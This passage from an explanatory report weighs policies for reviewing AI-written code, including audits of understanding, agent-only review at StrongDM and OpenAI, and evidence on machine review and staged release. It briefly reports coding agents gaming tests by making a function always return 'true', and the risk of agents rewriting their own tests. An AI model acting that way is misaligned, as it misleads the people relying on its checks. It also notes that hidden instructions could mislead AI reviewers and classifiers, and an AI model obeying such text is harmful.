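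2. They choose a *contribution*, a piece of work with its own purpose, such as adding a new dataset. It may consist of hundreds of changes. They should choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs.
3. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
4. For up to about ninety minutes, they ask what the contribution does, why its makers designed it that way and how it fails. The contributors can use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or produce answers. At least one of them must be able to answer on each important aspect.
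5. The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for closing the gaps, or a failure.
6. After a failure, the contributors stop developing the work, and the company pauses any release that depends on it, until they can show that they understand it. Repeated failures cost the whole unit its permission to release. Contributors can appeal, but the pause stays in force meanwhile.

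The paper illustrates the grading with two invented cases. In one, a team explains convincingly how its software ranks experiments and promotes the best result. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the team's lead says the software excludes it. In fact, the software fills in the run's missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. The team fails, even though reviewers had approved every change and the tests had passed. In the other case, an engineer passes despite a flawed analysis of an odd result, because he can explain what he did and what he still doesn't know. The audit tests understanding, so a team can pass it with mediocre work.

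Bodkin and colleagues also calculate how many audits a company needs. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 for the same chance. Finding one failure shows that a problem exists but gives little information about how common it is.

Bodkin and colleagues report no trial of this proposal. They have designed a pilot with 22 audits over about three months, in which failures would not stop any work. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, and about 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' initial training and access. They concede that if the pilot found no gaps in understanding, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too weak to expose the gaps.

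Halting a release gives managers a strong reason to care whether their staff understand the code. It also gives them a reason to pressure the auditors and to blame the engineer whose answer stopped the release. The proposal calls for independent auditors and prohibits retaliation or any effect on performance reviews. The prohibition will be hard to enforce because everyone waiting for the release will know which team held it up.

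A typical software company can't spend 45 hours on each audit, and Bodkin and colleagues leave the audit's use in ordinary software engineering to future research. But a small team could borrow the central idea by picking one recently merged high-risk change at random each week and spending twenty minutes questioning the people involved, without AI. It should question the reviewer separately from the author, because even a perfect explanation of the refund calculation from the author is no evidence that the reviewer read it.

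## Alternatives to mandatory human review

All the rules so far depend on someone reading at least the riskiest changes. A team that doubts this will happen can have AI systems review the changes, rely on tests and a gradual release to expose faults, or accept fewer changes.

### The case for ending it

Martin Monperrus, a researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues in *The End of Code Review* that coding agents can now do everything teams want from review. They can trace how data moves through a program, enforce naming conventions, search for known types of security hole and explain a change when asked. Besides the diff that a human reviewer reads, an agent can take in the tests, the history and the documentation, then write a fix and run it.

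He thinks having agents write code and people approve it is a dead end, because people approve what looks right and the review queue grows as the agents speed up. Better machine review also leaves fewer defects for people to find, so *p* in the earlier rule falls while the cost of a human review stays the same.

Monperrus would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. His proposal is therefore close to a system of risk tiers with a very large bottom tier.

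The evidence on silent approvals supports his point that people approve what looks right. But it shows that hurried review gives little assurance, which a team could also address by reviewing fewer changes more carefully. His claim about agents' ability is weaker. He presents no new data and relies partly on SWE-bench, a test in which the best agents fix more than 80% of real bugs from open-source projects. Someone had already found and described each of those bugs, but a reviewer has to notice faults that nobody has reported.

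StrongDM, a security infrastructure company, has a rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). McCarthy's team of three started in July 2025 and soon found that agents could pass narrow tests by making a function return "true" whatever the input. The team replaced tests with *scenarios*, which describe what a user does from start to finish. It often keeps them outside the codebase so an agent can't rewrite them to match its code. An AI system judges the results, and the team tracks the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. The team also built working copies of outside services such as Slack and Jira, which let it run thousands of scenarios an hour.

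That volume is an advantage over a human reader. If a fault affects one order in 10,000, 1,000 varied runs have about a 10% chance of triggering it, and 30,000 runs have a 95% chance. But if no scenario includes a gift card, no number of runs will expose a fault in gift-card refunds. A copied service also behaves only as its makers think the real one does, and they may be wrong. McCarthy gives no defect or incident figures. He suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use. That would pay for ten hours of human review at the earlier rate of $100 an hour, although most of the AI spending presumably pays for writing the code.

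OpenAI makes human review optional on one internal product. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote every line. Three engineers, later seven, directed the work and merged about 1,500 changes in five months, producing roughly a million lines, including documentation. At 240 lines an hour, reading them all once would take more than 4,100 hours, while three engineers have about 2,400 working hours in five months.

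Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they approve. Software also restricts which parts of the program can depend on which others, and its error messages include instructions for the agent to fix violations. Few requirements block a merge because, Lopopolo writes, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He says this approach would be irresponsible where changes arrive slowly, and that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment.

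The product had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, who can tolerate a broken feature more easily than a bank's customers. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code until they gave that job to agents too. Lopopolo doesn't know whether the design of such a codebase will stay coherent over several years.

### The case for keeping a person involved

By contrast, the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security organization, requires human review of every change, according to Newman and colleagues. They give security and human responsibility as the reasons for such rules. OWASP notes that many developers let agents run commands and edit files without confirming each step. The review before merging may then be the first time anyone looks at the work.

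Defra, the UK's environment department, also calls human review of AI-generated code essential, and requires a second reviewer where security is critical. It wants a person to approve any merge that a model's output would trigger, partly because hidden instructions in the text an AI system reads can't be fully blocked. Such instructions could mislead AI reviewers as well as the classifiers that grade risk, and adding more AI reviewers may not help if the same text misleads them all.

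Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's rules invert how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this. A company can still name an author of record for code that nobody has read, but that person can only accept the blame, not explain the decisions in the code.

Human review also spreads knowledge of the code. Monperrus expects agents to do this better by writing an explanation of each change when it merges. He concedes that teams would lose some informal conversation and suggests replacing it with pair programming and mentoring. But an engineer who had no reason to open the diff has little reason to read the explanation, and she may need that knowledge months later if the code fails while she is on call.

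*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* presents a wider causal theory that includes this loss. The researchers collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads and used an AI system to label the arguments in a sample of 3,100. From those labels they identified, largely by hand, 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. Most of the causal paths run through reviewers' attention to a change and their reviewing skill.

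In the theory, more code leads to shallower reviews, which teach reviewers less about the code and make their later reviews worse. Full automation gets changes merged faster but removes the reading that builds shared ownership. AI assistance can help reviewers find more in the same time by handling routine problems. But reviewers who then concentrate on design and intent may stop understanding the code itself, however carefully they work.

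Practitioners disagree about whether automated review improves quality and security, and the theory leaves both questions open. Its proposals still need testing, and they are drawn from public writing, in which vendors and early adopters are overrepresented. Teams can use the theory to decide what to measure. A team that tries machine review should count defects and also check whether its engineers can still explain the code.

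The same paper reports that human review of agents' work has become more common on GitHub. In its sample, the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to around 14% in early 2026, about the same as for human-written changes. This contrasts with the rising approval rates that Yu and colleagues found among individual reviewers. However, 40.1% of the agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. As in the study by Gao and colleagues, the comparison with human-written changes depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer.

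### Evidence on machine review

To catch defects that an AI reviewer misses, Monperrus mainly proposes using several independent agents and merging only if they all agree. Suppose each agent misses 30% of defects, and half of those, or 15% of all defects, depend on facts that no agent has access to, such as the finance team's habit of cancelling leaked discount codes. If the agents miss the other defects independently, two together miss 17.6% of all defects and three miss 15.5%, but adding more agents can't bring the figure below 15%.

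Extra agents also raise more false alarms. If each agent independently objects to 10% of sound changes, three agents hold up 27% of them. Writing down the missing facts may help more than adding a fourth agent. Lopopolo's team does this by keeping its design decisions in the repository.

Machine review may not reduce maintainers' work, either. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 open-source maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer with 1,902 who did not. The data cover 3,937 projects, mostly written in Python, from March 2024 to February 2026. After adopting the tool, maintainers handled about 10% more changes, with 14% more review comments on each.

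Changes from people rose sharply in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while changes from bots kept rising. People's changes also had about 14% fewer added lines. Xu and colleagues suggest that fast, predictable feedback encourages people to submit more at first. But maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have turned it on because they expected a busy period, so the tool may not have caused all of the increase.

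The effect on speed is also uncertain. At any given moment, an open change that Copilot had reviewed was about 4% more likely to merge if it came from a person, and about 21% less likely if it came from a bot, than a change Copilot hadn't reviewed. The comparison group contained changes from both people and bots, so the second figure may only mean that bots' changes merge slowly with or without Copilot. Most of the bots followed fixed rules, and coding agents' accounts submitted 1.7% of all changes, so the study provides little evidence about how machine review handles agents' work.

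*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined agent-written changes in the AIDev dataset that had received review comments but no formal approval or request for changes. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 changes on which only automated reviewers had commented, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 on which only people had. They closed 34.9% of the first group and 21.6% of the second without merging them.

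This doesn't show that machine review made the changes fail. Maintainers may have ignored changes they never wanted, leaving a bot as the only commenter. A low merge rate would be good if the bots had exposed bad code. Chowdhury and colleagues blame noise, because on 60% of the abandoned changes, fewer than 30% of the automated comments were useful. They judged usefulness partly by keywords and didn't calculate the same figure for merged changes, which may have received equally noisy comments.

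Their paper also quotes a 2025 report from Qodo, which sells AI review tools. In Qodo's survey of 609 developers, 81% of those who used AI reviewers reported better quality. The report also found that 80% of changes received no human comment when an AI reviewer was enabled. The 81% figure measures developers' opinions, and Qodo has a commercial interest in it. The 80% figure doesn't mean that the AI reviewer handled those changes alone, since people could have read and approved them without commenting.

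Developers at the company that Newman and colleagues studied also liked AI review. When surveyed, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviewing, and 4% said it had made it worse. Yet developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try it. While 54% said AI comments missed important problems at least half the time, 46% worried at least that often that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. The survey found helpful strategies for most problems with AI reviewers, but none for this overreliance.

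None of these studies measures how many faults reached users. Revert rates stayed flat at the company that He and colleagues studied and fell on the Claude Code team, but neither result isolates the effect of machine review from that of other changes. Machine review finds some real defects faster than any person can, but it is still unknown whether it finds enough of the serious ones to replace a careful human reviewer.

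### Tests, staged release and rollback

A team can also accept that some faults will get past its tests and try to limit the damage. In a *staged release*, new code first serves a small share of users, perhaps 1%, while software compares its errors and speed with those of the old version. If the figures look normal, the team extends the release to 10% of users and then to everyone. Otherwise it *rolls back*, returning users to the old version.

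If the online shop has 20,000 checkouts a day, the 1% stage covers 200 of them. Normally about four of these (2%) fail. A fault that breaks checkout for one customer in twenty raises this to about 14, which stands out on the first day. A fault that affects one checkout in 1,000 has an 82% chance of affecting none of the 200. Staged release therefore works best for faults that are common, appear quickly and affect something the team measures.

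For such faults, a quick rollback greatly reduces *L*, the loss in the earlier rule. If it limits a $5,000 checkout failure to $50, a human review that catches 40% of defects is worth only 40 cents on a change with a 2% chance of that fault. Lopopolo's remark about cheap corrections fits this case.

Gradual release with rollback isn't well suited to data leaks. If an order page shows customers each other's addresses, no error appears and checkout works normally, so the release will probably reach everyone. Rollback stops the leak once somebody notices it, but by then strangers have already seen the addresses. Security holes are similar, because they may have no visible effect until an attacker finds them.

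Slow data corruption also gets through. Suppose new code deducts one loyalty point too few whenever a customer spends points, and nobody notices for six weeks. If one order in ten uses points, that makes 84,000 wrong balances. Rolling back the code corrects only future orders, and restoring a six-week-old backup would erase every order made since, so the team has to recalculate every balance.

Some changes can't be undone. If an agent deletes a column from the customer database, the old version of the program may fail when restored because it still expects the column. Rollback also can't unsend an email or recover a payment sent to the wrong person. A team can make more changes reversible by adding a replacement column first and keeping the old one until nothing uses it. It can then concentrate human review on the step that deletes data.

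Faster output also makes it harder to find the cause of a problem. If the shop releases 100 changes a day and watches each for a day, any of about 100 changes could explain a drop in sales. Later changes may depend on the faulty one, so removing it could break them.

### Bans, caps and quick closure

Machine review and staged release help a team handle a large volume of code, while bans, caps and quick closure reduce the volume that people have to read. The fifteen overloaded reviewers from the earlier example could read everything carefully if their team submitted 19,200 fewer lines a week. An open-source project can refuse that much work because it has no obligation to strangers, but a company that pays for AI tools to produce more code will find it harder.

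A ban on AI-written code is the simplest restriction, and about a fifth of the projects in Robles and German's sample have one. It saves reviewers' time only if contributors follow it, and it also excludes good changes submitted by people who understand them.

A cap on how many changes an author can have open at once limits how fast she can submit them, and that limit tightens automatically when reviewers fall behind. If she may have three changes open and each takes two days to get through review, she can submit at most 1.5 a day. If the wait doubles, she can submit at most 0.75 a day. She can get around the cap by making each change larger, so the policy also needs a size limit. A reviewer who wants to help her can still approve changes unread to make room for more.

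Quick closure lets maintainers reject a poor change after a brief look. Suppose a project receives 100 changes from newcomers, of which 20 are worth merging, and a full review takes half an hour. Reviewing them all takes 50 hours. If a two-minute look correctly closes 90% of the poor changes and wrongly closes 20% of the good ones, 24 changes remain and the total review time falls to about 15 hours. The project loses four good changes and perhaps the contributors who wrote them. Asterisk and Rust let reviewers close changes that break their AI rules, but they haven't published how often such closures are wrong.

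Another option is to stop rewarding people for submissions. Xu and colleagues mention that cURL, an open-source data-transfer tool, ended its bug bounty program in January 2026. The program had paid people to report security faults, and maintainers were spending time on poor AI-generated reports that yielded few useful findings. A company creates a similar incentive for code changes when it rewards developers for the number they merge.

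### What reviewers say helps

Newman and colleagues asked developers which strategies, apart from using AI as a reviewer, their teams had tried and which two had helped most. The table shows eight of the fourteen:

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Expect a self-review before submission | 41% | 27% |
| Give reviewers more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
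| Document unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Have management encourage review | 27% | 16% |
| Require changes to be ready before review | 41% | 15% |
| Block changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Explain how AI was used and what the author understands | 18% | 10% |

Size blocks rank low partly because few respondents had seen one. Assuming respondents chose only strategies they had seen, about six in ten of those who had seen size blocks put them in their top two. The share for self-review is about two thirds, so the gap nearly disappears. On the same assumption, only about a third of those who had seen extra people or hours put that option in their top two.

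These figures measure perceived helpfulness, and nobody checked whether teams with self-review or size blocks merged fewer faults. Respondents also answered as reviewers, who benefit when authors do more of the work. The self-review option included running an AI review tool before submission, so the 27% doesn't reflect only authors reading their own code.

### The policies compared

The last column of this table is about whether a policy reduces faults, a stricter test than whether people like it or merge changes faster.

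| Policy | Human cost | Faults it catches best | Main failure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Low for reviewers; authors must split their work | Faults a tired reader would miss in a long diff | Authors split changes arbitrarily, and small changes can be dangerous | Moderate that people review smaller changes better; none for an exact limit |
| Second reviewer | Doubles the reading | Slips that the first reader missed | Both miss the same faults or rely on each other | Weak; a small experiment found no clear benefit |
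| Code owner approval | Falls on the few who know the code | Code that doesn't fit the system around it | Owners become overloaded | Little direct evidence |
| Senior sign-off | High, for the busiest people | Poor plans and designs | Seniors approve on sight | Very weak; the best-known case is disputed |
| Author duties | Grows with each author's own output | Obvious errors, missing tests and unclear intent | Authors sign without reading | Weak; surveys and experiments outside programming |
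| Risk tiers | Lower overall, with more time for risky changes | Faults in code that the team knows is sensitive | The classifier grades a risky change as safe | Promising company results without comparable groups |
| Checks of understanding | Minutes per change, or days for a full audit | Faults that show up when someone has to explain the code | People answer with AI or by habit | Some experiments on other tasks; no trial of full audits |
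| Machine review | Low per change, plus time spent on false alarms | Common coding errors and known security flaws | It misses facts outside the code and encourages overreliance | Mixed; large studies of workload and merging, not of faults that reached users |
| Tests, staged release and rollback | Setup and monitoring | Common, visible and reversible faults | Leaks, slow corruption and irreversible damage get through | Strong logic for visible faults; OpenAI and StrongDM give no defect rates |
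| Bans, caps and quick closure | Low for reviewers; authors lose some good work | None directly, but reviewers have more time per change | People hide AI use, and projects reject sound changes | Very weak; mostly policies and single cases |
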